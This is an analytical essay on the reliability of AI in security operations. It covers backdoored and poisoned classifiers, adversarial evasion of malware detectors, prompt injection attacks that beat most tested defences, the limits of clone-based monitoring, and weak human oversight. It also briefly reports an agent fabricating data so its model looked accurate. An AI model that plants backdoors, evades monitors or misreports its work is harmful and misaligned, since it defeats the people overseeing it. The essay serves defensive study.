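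Their first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest company adds a hidden signature check to the classifier. If the fine details of an application contain a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Without the key, finding even one input whose answer the hidden check changes would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

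This method works on any classifier, but the proof assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. Someone who could examine the classifier's code might find the signature check. The second method works even against a tester who can see the whole model and its training data. The company follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the procedure's random numbers. The proof for this method covers only certain simple models, including one type of network with a single hidden layer, so it does not show that the same is possible in the much deeper networks behind current AI agents.

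Both proofs assume that the trainer is malicious, that the tester has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts think. The first assumption matters most to a firm choosing a product, because the proofs describe what a dishonest vendor could do. An outsider who slips a few files into an honest vendor's training data has much less power.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, a defender can learn the rule for which inputs set it off. The defender needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The model must have learned the rule from the attacker's examples during training, so the defender can run the same training process to learn it. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that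 is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a firm that suspects nothing doesn't have any. Kaneko also distinguishes recovering the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof applies to attacks that work through labels, so it doesn't obviously extend to attacks like those of Severi and colleagues, which used correct labels.

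### What can formal guarantees cover?

If a customer specifies exactly how a supplier should train a model, cryptographic methods can in principle let the supplier prove that it followed the instructions. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. They add that this approach suits a supplier that only provides computing power. It is much harder to apply to a supplier hired for its expertise, because the customer then has no fixed procedure to check. The proof also wouldn't show that the data were clean, because a model trained exactly as instructed will still learn from poisoned files.

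Other guarantees concern small changes to an input. One method adds random noise to the input before classifying it, which can cancel a backdoor's effect if the attacker's changes are small enough. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the defender needs to know how large those changes could be, and that a malicious trainer who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to survive it. Guarantees limited to small changes are also hard to apply to malware, because an attacker can often add a lot of harmless content to a program without affecting what it does.

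It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that this depends on the pattern that the correct answers follow, and not on the model. The simplest illustration is a model that should compute a function f for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). A user who wants the answer for a suspicious input x can pick a random number r, ask the model about x + r and about r, and subtract:

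f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect, provided the model is right about nearly all random inputs. It is hard to see how this could work for malware. Adding random numbers to a program usually breaks it, and the user can't learn anything about the original from whether the broken program is harmful.

### Are these attacks rare outside the laboratory?

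A sceptic could object that researchers often give their hypothetical attackers generous conditions, while real intruders have easier options, such as stealing a password. This objection has some merit. The backdoors that Severi and colleagues tested became much less effective under realistic restrictions. Lan and colleagues target other detectors, whose makers use antivirus verdicts as labels, and do not claim that antivirus vendors retrain their main products on public submissions. All of these experiments measure how often attempted attacks succeed, not how often real attackers attempt them.

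A firm needs to consider both how often an attack is attempted and how often it succeeds. Suppose that one firm in 10,000 faces an attempted backdoor in a given year, and that 97% of attempts succeed. A firm's chance of being compromised this way is a little under 0.01%. If one firm in ten faces prompt injection and the attack succeeds against 12% of those firms, the chance is 1.2%, more than 100 times higher. The attempt rates are invented, but the example shows why the attack with the highest success rate in a laboratory may not deserve the most attention.

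Attackers do get malicious files past security products. Košťál and Jureček describe a newer version of EMBER, with files collected between September 2023 and December 2024. It includes 6,315 malicious files that at first evaded every antivirus product on VirusTotal. The makers of these files may have been trying to beat conventional detection rules rather than machine learning. Still, the objection looks weak for deceptive inputs, since malware authors already have good reason to make their files hard to detect. It is also fairly weak for prompt injection, which may require only an extra line of text in a request the intruder was going to send anyway.

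The objection is stronger for backdoors. An attacker has to prepare well in advance and cannot be sure that a vendor will train on his files or that a backdoor will survive later updates. But a lack of known cases would not be very reassuring. If 50 backdoors had succeeded and each had a 2% chance of discovery, there would still be a 36% chance that nobody had found any. The discovery rate might well be low because, as Taddeo and colleagues observed, a skilful attack may change a system's behaviour too little for anyone to notice, even after the trigger has activated the backdoor.

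The likelihood of a backdoor also depends on the target. A small accountancy firm can reasonably assume that nobody will spend a year poisoning its malware detector when a phishing email might work within days. But the operator of a power grid may face a foreign intelligence service willing to put in that time.

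## Would the safeguards proposed in 2019 make security AI reliable?

Taddeo and colleagues proposed three safeguards for AI used in critical national infrastructure, such as power grids. They wanted standards to require suppliers to develop the AI in house, train it against simulated attacks and monitor it constantly by comparing it with an identical copy. Even with these safeguards, they expected organisations to keep some control over the AI. So a fair test of the safeguards is whether they reduce the mistakes an AI system makes under attack.

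Suppose a grid operator buys a malware classifier that checks a million files a day and an AI agent that triages alerts. The agent's supplier rents the underlying language model from an AI company.

### Does it matter who builds the AI?

In the 2019 paper, "in house" means at the supplier, so the grid operator could still buy both products. The supplier would have to develop the models itself, and collect, check and securely store the training and testing data. This is meant to prevent tampering during development. Taddeo and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who breaks into a commercial cloud service may gain access to both a supplier's model and its training data. They accepted that in-house development would not prevent every attack, but expected it to prevent many that reach data or models over the internet.

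A supplier of malware classifiers could follow most of this advice if it paid for its own computers and for staff to look after the data. But it would still need to train on real malware, which criminals write, and on a wide range of harmless programs from outside. In the experiments by Severi and colleagues, the poisoned files were harmless programs with correct labels, so a supplier could store them very securely and still train a backdoor into its classifier. A small supplier may also protect its own servers less well than a large cloud company would.

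The agent's supplier would find the advice much harder to follow. Training a leading language model costs far more than most security companies can afford, so they rent or download someone else's, and they usually can't check the text it was trained on. The supplier could train a small model of its own, but it would probably be worse at investigating alerts, so the operator might miss more attacks.

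In-house development also gives less protection if attackers can get a copy of the finished model. Google developed Magika, a classifier that identifies a file's type, and Gmail uses it to help send attachments to the right malware scanner. Google also published Magika, and Gmail ran the same version. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on the public copy and could make it misidentify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes, without breaking the files. With Gmail's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF past its scanners to their own account, though they also had to get around some simpler checks.

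Keeping Gmail's version private would have helped, but only partly. When the team attacked a model with the same design but different random starting values, the success rate fell from about 90% to 35%, even with ten bytes changed. They recovered much of the loss by training several imitation models and looking for changes that fooled all of them. This case partly supports the recommendation by Pupillo and colleagues' task force to place "appropriate limitations" on publishing model parameters, though publication also lets independent researchers look for weaknesses.

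### What can a buyer check instead?

In its 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate accepts that suppliers use pretrained models, outside datasets and other companies' services, and does not tell buyers to insist on in-house development. It warns that a buyer may inherit a compromise from any of these models, datasets or services. It recommends that buyers obtain a bill of materials for each product, listing its models, data sources, outside services and hosting arrangements. It also recommends that buyers set security requirements for suppliers, including a duty to report vulnerabilities and incidents.

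The guidance includes questions for vendors. The grid operator could ask how the supplier protects the agent against poisoning and malicious inputs, and whether the supplier can show where the model came from and how it has changed. The operator should also find out whether the supplier will retrain the model on the operator's data, and whether the operator can switch off the AI features.

A complete and accurate bill of materials can still list a model that contains a backdoor. Once somebody discovers the backdoor, an operator with 40 security products could use the bill of materials to find out that afternoon which products use the affected model, instead of waiting for 40 suppliers to reply. The guidance also suggests returning to an earlier version of a model when an organisation suspects poisoning, which is possible only if somebody has kept one and knows it predates the poisoning.

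The Directorate says that vendor claims and demonstrations are not enough, and that buyers should test a tool in their own environment before they depend on it. The operator should also rehearse working without the tool. The tests should include noisy data, missing information and malicious activity. They would show, for example, whether the tool can handle the operator's unusual industrial equipment, which the supplier may never have tested. They are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the operator doesn't know what triggers it.

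Supplier checks therefore only partly replace in-house development. An operator that makes these checks knows which suppliers it depends on and has some power over them, but it still depends on them.

### Training on deliberately difficult inputs

Adversarial training aims to reduce the number of deceptive inputs that succeed. A program alters malicious files until the classifier calls them harmless. The developer adds the altered files to the training data, labels them malicious and trains the classifier again. The program then looks for alterations that fool the new version, and the cycle repeats. Developers can write the aim as

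min over φ of the average of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f(x′; φ), y) ]

Here *x* is a file, *y* is its correct label, and f is the classifier with weights φ. L measures the classifier's error, and Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of the file that the developer considers. The inner step finds the version in that set with the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. An attacker can use altered versions outside the set.

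In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) built a program that learns to disguise malicious Android apps by adding pieces of harmless ones. Without access to the detectors' workings, the program got 78.8% of its malware past seven types of detector within 20 tries. The team then gave the program full access to the detectors and used it to train them over 15 rounds. Afterwards the program succeeded only 9.9% of the time, and a different attack succeeded 16.3% of the time.

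The team also trained detectors against only half of the available alterations. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with access to all of them succeeded 91.3% of the time. Taddeo and colleagues had warned that the method works only as well as the simulated attacker, and wanted standards to specify how refined that attacker must be. These results support the warning but make the standard hard to write. A detector could pass a certification test with a failure rate of 8.7% and then miss more than 90% of attacks from someone with a wider choice of alterations. A certificate would at least have to state which alterations the testers used.

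Adversarial training can also make a detector worse at its ordinary work. McFadden and colleagues used a score out of 100 that combines catching malware with avoiding false alarms. In the first month after training, the average score fell from 80.4 to 74.8. For the Gmail classifier, training against attacks that change ten bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, which would mean 30,000 mistakes per million files instead of 10,000. Training against 15-byte changes reduced accuracy to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training allowed for still succeeded almost every time.

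Nasr and colleagues therefore dropped adversarial training and scrambled the input with a secret key before passing it to the classifier. Even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only about 20% of the time. Google put this defence into Gmail, but it would not stop someone who stole both the key and the model.

A classifier can be made more resistant to attack without losing accuracy. *RoMA* (2025) describes a method for attributing malware to its source that improved both accuracy on unaltered files and resistance to attack. Košťál and Jureček found that simply adding correctly labelled evasive malware to the training data made evasion less common. The grid operator should therefore ask for the classifier's results on both ordinary and altered files, because either figure alone could mislead.

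The supplier also cannot harden a classifier just once. Over three years, McFadden and colleagues' detectors averaged 26.7 on a combined score if they were never updated, compared with 49.8 if they were updated monthly. But when the team hardened detectors and then updated them with ordinary files, an attack that had almost never worked began to succeed 19.4% of the time. Adding new adversarial examples to each update kept the attack's success rate at 0.6%, with almost no loss of ordinary performance. The attack stayed the same in this comparison, so a real attacker who adapted might succeed more often.

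### What happens when attackers adapt?

Developers have also tried to harden language models against prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against this and related attacks, including several that train the model on examples of attacks. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and a competition for human attackers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On a selection of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

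Other evaluations have had similar results. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), one filter that rewrites incoming text worked well until the attacker took its design into account, and then it began to fail noticeably. The paper recommends making such adaptive attacks a standard part of testing. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers have done little such testing on agents that browse the web.

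These attackers had a lot of computing power, and some knew the defence in detail, so the results do not mean that an ordinary criminal would succeed nine times out of ten. Simple filters still stop careless attackers, but a grid operator has to consider capable ones too. If a supplier has tested its agent only on a fixed list of old attacks, the operator learns very little from those tests about how the agent would handle a capable attacker.

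### Comparing the AI with a clone

The third safeguard is for failures that appear after installation. The supplier would keep a clone of the AI system in a controlled environment and regularly subject it to simulated attacks. The clone's behaviour would serve as a baseline, and differences between that baseline and the live system's behaviour would raise alerts.

Taddeo and colleagues did not specify whether the clone should process copies of the live inputs or only its own test inputs, and this choice determines what the comparison can detect.

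| What has gone wrong | Clone processes copies of the live inputs | Clone processes its own test inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system had a backdoor before anyone copied it | Both make the same mistake | The mistake appears only if a test contains the trigger |
| An attacker sends a deceptive file | It fools both | A similar test file may reveal the weakness |
| Someone alters the live system after installation | The two disagree when the alteration affects a decision | The two may differ, but so do their inputs |

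If the clone receives the same inputs as the live system, it can help detect tampering with that system. But if the backdoor that worried Taddeo and colleagues was there from the start, it would be in both systems.

If the two systems receive separate inputs, a difference between their results may only mean that they have seen different files. Suppose the live classifier normally flags 1% of the million files it checks each day, or 10,000. Chance alone would typically change that count by about 100 from day to day. If an attacker uses a backdoor to get one file through, the count falls by one, which nobody would notice.

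A clone is also harder to use when the classifier keeps learning after installation. If the clone learns from the same files, poisoned files will corrupt both. If it doesn't, the two will gradually diverge even when nothing is wrong, and someone has to work out which differences matter.

The simulated attacks on the clone are the most valuable part of the proposal. Testers can attack the clone as hard as they like without endangering the grid, and they may find weaknesses before an intruder does. They could find these weaknesses even if nobody compared the clone with the live system.

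### A thousand alarms a day

Suppose the clone receives a copy of every file, and the two classifiers disagree harmlessly on 0.1% of them. At a million files a day, that produces 1,000 false alarms. If one further disagreement comes from a real attack, the share of alarms that are genuine is

1 ÷ 1,001 ≈ 0.1%

Spending five minutes on every alarm would take about 83 hours a day, which is more than ten analysts could cover in eight-hour shifts. The operator could ignore small differences in the classifiers' scores, but Taddeo and colleagues themselves warned that a skilled attacker may cause only small ones.

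They recognised that a 0% threshold, at which any difference raises an alarm, could make monitoring unworkable. But they thought it might be practical for a system developed in house that had gone through adversarial training, because harmless differences would then be rare.

A 0% threshold is probably workable for a fixed malware classifier, mostly because two copies of the same program normally give the same answer to the same file, regardless of who wrote the program or how they trained it. Harmless differences come mainly from practical faults, such as an update that reaches one copy an hour before the other. If careful engineering reduced these differences to one in ten million files, a system checking a million files a day would raise one false alarm every ten days. On a day with a real disagreement, an alarm would have about a 91% chance of being genuine.

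For a fixed classifier, though, comparing the installed files with the shipped version detects most tampering with less computation. The clone can also detect attacks that leave those files unchanged, such as altering the program only in the computer's memory, but it roughly doubles the computation needed. And if the supplier runs the clone, as Taddeo and colleagues proposed, the operator has to send the supplier a copy of every file, which creates a new store of sensitive data to protect.

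### Can a language model have a clone?

The agent is harder to compare with a clone, because the same language model can give different answers to the same input. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, the model always picks the word with the highest score, so two copies should give the same answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated runs differed even at zero.

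*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains how this happens. A server usually processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can affect the total. If a computer kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101. A tiny difference in a total can change which of two closely matched words gets the higher score, and everything the model writes afterwards may change as well.

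In a test of a commercial service from OpenAI, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found such differences at only a small number of positions in the text. But one different word may lead an agent to check a different log. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that longer outputs vary more. This is a problem for agents that write out long chains of reasoning. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites research in which accuracy on the same tests varied by more than ten percentage points between runs at zero temperature.

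A 0% threshold on the agent's wording would therefore be unworkable. The operator could instead compare only the two copies' decisions to close or escalate alerts. But if the agent handled 3,000 alerts a day and the copies harmlessly disagreed about 2% of them, there would still be 60 false alarms a day. Some would be worth reading anyway, since an alert the copies disagree about may be a difficult one.

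Engineers can remove the variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers at the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from a language model in 1,000 repeated runs. Their first version reduced the amount of text the system could process by about 61.5%, so the operator would need about 2.6 times as much computing power for the agent alone, or 5.2 times to run a clone as well. A newer method applies the stricter procedure only to the requests that need it, so it needs less computing power. Both methods are of little use to a supplier that rents its model and can't control how the AI company runs it. *Stochastic CHAOS* also warns that such companies may change the model behind a name without saying so, so the supplier may not know whether the live agent and the clone are using the same model.

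Even a perfect clone of the agent would follow the same injected instructions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences, including a more sophisticated version of the clone idea that runs the model twice with different instructions and compares the actions it attempts. Attackers who knew how this defence worked still succeeded 95% of the time, because they could write text that affected only one of the two runs.

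A cheaper check, which may be more useful here, would be to give the agent the same 500 old alerts from known attacks every night. If it usually misses about 15 of them and one night misses 30, something has probably changed, perhaps the rented model. Pupillo and colleagues moved in this direction in 2021, when they restated the third safeguard as constant monitoring "or punctual checks", presumably meaning checks at particular times. The 2019 paper had explicitly rejected checks at intervals, and they would miss an attacker who alters the agent after one test and restores it before the next.

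### How much assurance would all three give?

Taddeo and colleagues let smaller firms adopt only some of the safeguards because all three may be too expensive for average commercial products. How much a firm adopts might depend on its business and on the system it needs to protect.

However, the customer does not bear all the costs. A supplier can harden its classifier once and sell that version to everyone, so a small accountancy firm can benefit from adversarial training without arranging any. Running a clone on each customer's live files costs more with every customer, and a small firm can most easily do without this safeguard. But size is a poor guide to how much protection a firm needs, since a company with 12 employees may need all three safeguards if it maintains the grid's control software.

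If the grid operator had all three safeguards, it would have fairly good evidence that outsiders had not reached its supplier's models through a cloud service, that the classifier resisted a known list of alterations, and that nobody had changed the live version since installation. This is much better than a vendor's assurance, but an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed. Suppose each malicious program has a 9.9% chance of getting past the hardened classifier, the average success rate McFadden and colleagues reported for their own attack after 15 rounds of training. If the chances are independent, an attacker with 20 different programs has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

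The operator would also have no figure for attacks outside the tests. A dishonest employee at the supplier could have planted a backdoor before anyone made the clone, or an attacker could find an alteration the training did not include. Trust in both products would remain unwarranted by the 2019 paper's standard, because nobody could adequately assess the probability of these failures. The operator would still need limits on what the agent may do and people to review its decisions. Strict limits can contain the damage from an attack that all three safeguards have missed.

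## Can people supervise security AI effectively?

At three in the morning, the grid operator's AI agent asks the analyst on duty for permission to disconnect a computer that engineers use to control substations. Waiting could be dangerous if an intruder has taken over the computer. But if the agent is wrong, disconnecting the computer will needlessly leave the engineers unable to control part of the grid. The operator depends on the analyst to notice if the agent has made a mistake and refuse permission.

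An analyst can supervise a security agent effectively only if she has the authority to refuse its requests, evidence from somewhere other than the agent's own summary, and enough time and skill to read and understand that evidence. She also needs an interface that shows the request and the evidence together and makes refusing as easy as approving. If one of these is missing, the others may not help. For example, an analyst with an hour to spare and access to every log can't prevent a mistake if only her manager may refuse a request.

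Dykstra adds that someone has to be responsible for each decision, the system should show what remains unknown, and the organisation has to revisit its assumptions when the system changes. For example, the analyst may have learned to rely on the agent's judgement of remote logins before the supplier replaced the underlying model.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, distinguishes approving an action from understanding it. If a rule requires only approval, a person can satisfy it without understanding the action at all. He points out that several coding agents prompt people to approve commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available.

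### How often do analysts catch an AI's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An analyst may follow a wrong recommendation or fail to look for a problem because the machine reported none.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured how well analysts supervise a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, and 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails. Of the analysts, 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, while a control group of 52 worked without the agent. The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono introduced errors by reversing some of its verdicts and giving a plausible reason for each.

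When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, the analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. When it had wrongly flagged a harmless email, they were not significantly more likely than the control group to judge the email malicious (54% against 48%). Deferring to the agent also helped them recognise harmless emails. They judged 86% of the harmless emails it had cleared to be harmless, compared with 65% in the control group.

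The size of the effect is uncertain because each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email. The two groups also saw their emails in different orders, which may explain part of the gap. Some deference was reasonable, since Bono had told the analysts using the agent that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, and Bono concludes that having analysts re-read them brings little benefit, but his figures suggest a more complicated answer. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails in a week, 120 of them malicious, and the agent clears 880, including 24 malicious ones. If analysts behaved as they did in the trial, the results would be roughly as follows.

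| Who re-reads the 880 cleared emails | Malicious emails still missed | Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Analyst time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 24 | 0 | 0 hours |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | 11 | 120 | 26 hours |
| Analysts who don't see it | 4 | 300 | 35 hours |

(The paper labels its times per email as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.)

Hiding the verdict makes the second reading much better at finding attacks, but it also produces 180 more false alarms. Whether either kind of review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed email could do. In the earlier example of a £500 weekly check for a £2m failure, the analyst caught 80% of failures. If she caught only 54%, the check would pay for itself when the weekly chance of failure was above about 0.046%, instead of 0.031%. Automation bias makes human review less valuable, but a mediocre review can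 still be worth its cost when a failure would do a lot of damage.

The trial was also an easier test of attention than most SOC work, because a fifth of the emails were malicious. People lose attention when they deal with a long run of alerts that nearly all turn out to be false, which is called alert fatigue. In the environment Ndichu and colleagues described, about 0.01% of alerts came from real attacks, so an analyst who closed 100 alerts a shift would meet a real attack about once in 100 shifts.

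AI that removes false alarms should reduce alert fatigue, but it may make automation bias worse. If an agent makes one mistake in every 1,000 requests, an analyst who handles 50 requests a day will encounter a mistake about once every 20 working days, and by then she may have stopped looking for them.

### Why do people follow advice they doubt?

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, told 15 participants that they were testing a chatbot for setting up a new work laptop. They each had five tasks, in varying order: choosing a password, configuring the firewall that controls network connections, setting up antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive and setting the screen lock. For each participant's last two tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a chatbot they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password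 of three or four characters or running more than one antivirus program at once.

Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. The paper also reports that participants completed 16 of the 30 manipulated tasks using bad advice. These figures don't quite match, since eight people following bad advice on two tasks each and four following it on one each would make 20 tasks.

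The researchers classified participants as distrusting the bad chatbot in 17 cases and trusting it in 11. One participant had little confidence in the firewall instructions but followed them because she had never configured a firewall. Participants were better at rejecting advice that conflicted with something they already understood, such as the risk of leaving a screen unlocked. The antivirus advice was more persuasive because a second line of defence sounds sensible. Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when it correctly told them which menus to open, although correct directions were no evidence that the advice was sound.

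This is weak evidence about professional analysts, whom the researchers excluded. The participants had no internet access and were instructed to ask the chatbot, so they had little chance to check its advice and some reason to feel they should follow it. The sample is also very small. If 12 of 15 people follow at least some bad advice, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. Without a comparison group that received the same advice in a printed manual, nobody can tell how much of the effect was due to the chatbot.

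The situation is realistic for a small firm without security staff, though. An office manager who has to approve an AI tool's firewall changes may have the authority to refuse them but not know what to do instead.

### What do analysts do with language models at work?

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. About 31% involved understanding, analysing or writing computer commands, and 22% involved writing or editing text. Most exchanges were short. The analysts generally used GPT-4 to make sense of evidence and made the important decisions themselves. *AI cybersecurity study*, an account of this research by the Australian science agency CSIRO, says they preferred evidence and context that supported their own decision-making.

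This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the analysts supervised GPT-4 well. Singh and colleagues studied the analysts' questions but did not evaluate GPT-4's answers. If GPT-4 wrongly describes a suspicious command as routine maintenance, the analyst may close the alert because of that mistake, even though the decision is hers. The participants were also volunteers at one company, and their model had no access to internal systems, so they were supervising a model that could give advice but not act on it.

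*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners were given five risks of language models to rate, and they rated over-reliance highest. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output, and blamed time pressure, tiredness and habit, among other things. One SOC manager described how staff skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip another, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

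These are perceptions, and people may exaggerate how carefully they check. But both the interviews and Bono's trial suggest that missed attacks are the main danger. Most of the practitioners therefore wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This would help only up to a point, because too many false alarms would bring back alert fatigue.

### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

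An explanation can help an analyst find a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In later research he cites, results were better when people could check the explanation against a source or notice an inconsistency in it.

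*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports another experiment, which concerned parole decisions. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). Agreement is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, since the AI is sometimes right.

Confidence scores can also mislead analysts. An analyst who sees "95% malicious" may assume that 95 out of 100 such verdicts are correct, but a model's raw scores may not match its accuracy. If only 70 are correct, the score misleads her more than having no score would. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) argues from a simulation that raw scores can lead to worse triage, especially under time pressure. The concern is plausible, but a simulation can't show how strongly real analysts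 would react.

Lumbroso proposes that each important decision come with the condition that would have reversed it. The grid operator's agent might propose disconnecting the engineers' computer because it contacted an unknown server, and add that it would have left the computer alone if the server had belonged to the maintenance contractor. The analyst can check who owns the server. The agent could still invent the condition, but the analyst would have something specific to test. Lumbroso supports the proposal with cases from his own work, which he does not present as controlled evidence.

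Another option is to show the agent's verdict only after the analyst has recorded her own. Singh and colleagues note that delaying AI output can reduce over-reliance but may lead people to ignore good advice. This approach also takes longer.

### Is there time to decide before an intruder moves?

The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. In the criminal intrusions it observed, the average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest in 2025 took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells rapid-response products, so it benefits when customers worry about speed, and its cases may not be typical of all intrusions. But even if the true average were twice as long, people would have less than an hour to review a response before the intruder reached a second machine.

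Slankamenac estimated that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering evidence about an alert. By then, the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data would already have moved. An agent can shorten this stage considerably. Suppose it gathers the evidence in two minutes and the analyst needs five minutes to check it. If she starts immediately, she can decide in seven minutes. If she has four other such checks to finish first, she decides after 27 minutes, and if she has five, after 32. Sending her fewer requests may therefore help more than asking her to read faster.

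No analyst can review a request properly in 27 seconds. For intrusions that fast, the organisation has to let software act first and have a person review the action afterwards, or accept that approval will sometimes come too late. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed disagreed about this. One analyst thought a delay was riskier than a mistaken lockout, because an administrator could unlock the account the next day. Another thought automated responses were too dangerous.

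Many intrusions also continue long after the first breakout. Intruders went undetected for a median of 11 days in the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2024. Defenders had plenty of time to review evidence in such cases, but nobody had recognised the attack, so a second look at closed alerts might have helped more than faster approval, which wouldn't have made a difference.

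### Does automation wear away the skill that supervision needs?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which are often the hardest. People also have to monitor the machine, although they are poor at watching for rare events over long periods. They lose practice at the work they would have to take over if the machine failed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

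She also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions because it can make them faster or better than a person, the person can't properly check each one as it happens. The analyst may be able to judge only whether the agent's overall behaviour looks acceptable.

Skill matters because a flawed result can look finished. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals an AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions made clear that the data didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up this information from the same data it then used for its predictions, so the model looked very accurate without showing that it could predict who would leave. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this error. People who delegated more finished more of the task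 but were more likely to produce invalid work. Experts checked the agent's output more often and finished less.

The study was small and its task was unrelated to security, but it suggests that a manager who measures only how many alerts a team closes may reward the wrong behaviour. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees thought only experts could reliably spot a language model's mistakes, although others considered the models most useful for junior staff.

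One analyst feared that SOCs would raise a generation who depend completely on language models, but the clearest measurements of lost skill come from other professions. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

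*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Investigating an intrusion is probably more like these mental tasks than like handling the controls, though the study does not show how quickly an analyst's skills would fade.

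Junior analysts may never acquire the skills in the first place. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that his SOC's search assistant saves time because juniors ask it questions instead of asking senior staff. Another organisation uses a language model to train new employees and reports that they learn their jobs faster. But people can learn procedures quickly and still get little practice at judging unusual cases.

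An organisation could help keep its analysts in practice by having them handle a random share of alerts without AI. With 3,000 alerts a day, a 5% share would be 150 alerts, or five hours of work at two minutes each. The analysts' verdicts would also provide an independent check on the agent.

### Can a requirement for human oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. The policies rely on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, but research on how people use algorithms suggests that they often can't. Green concluded that requiring oversight can therefore make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. It can also shift blame from the people who built or chose the algorithm to the person responsible for overseeing it.

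The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a failure as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The grid operator's analyst could easily become one. If the agent sends her 200 requests in an eight-hour shift, she has 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks. When one of her approvals cuts off a substation, the log will record her name. It probably won't record who decided that one person could handle 200 requests, or who bought the agent on the assurance that a person would check everything. A security executive interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked whether the analyst, the manager, the executive or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake, and had no answer.

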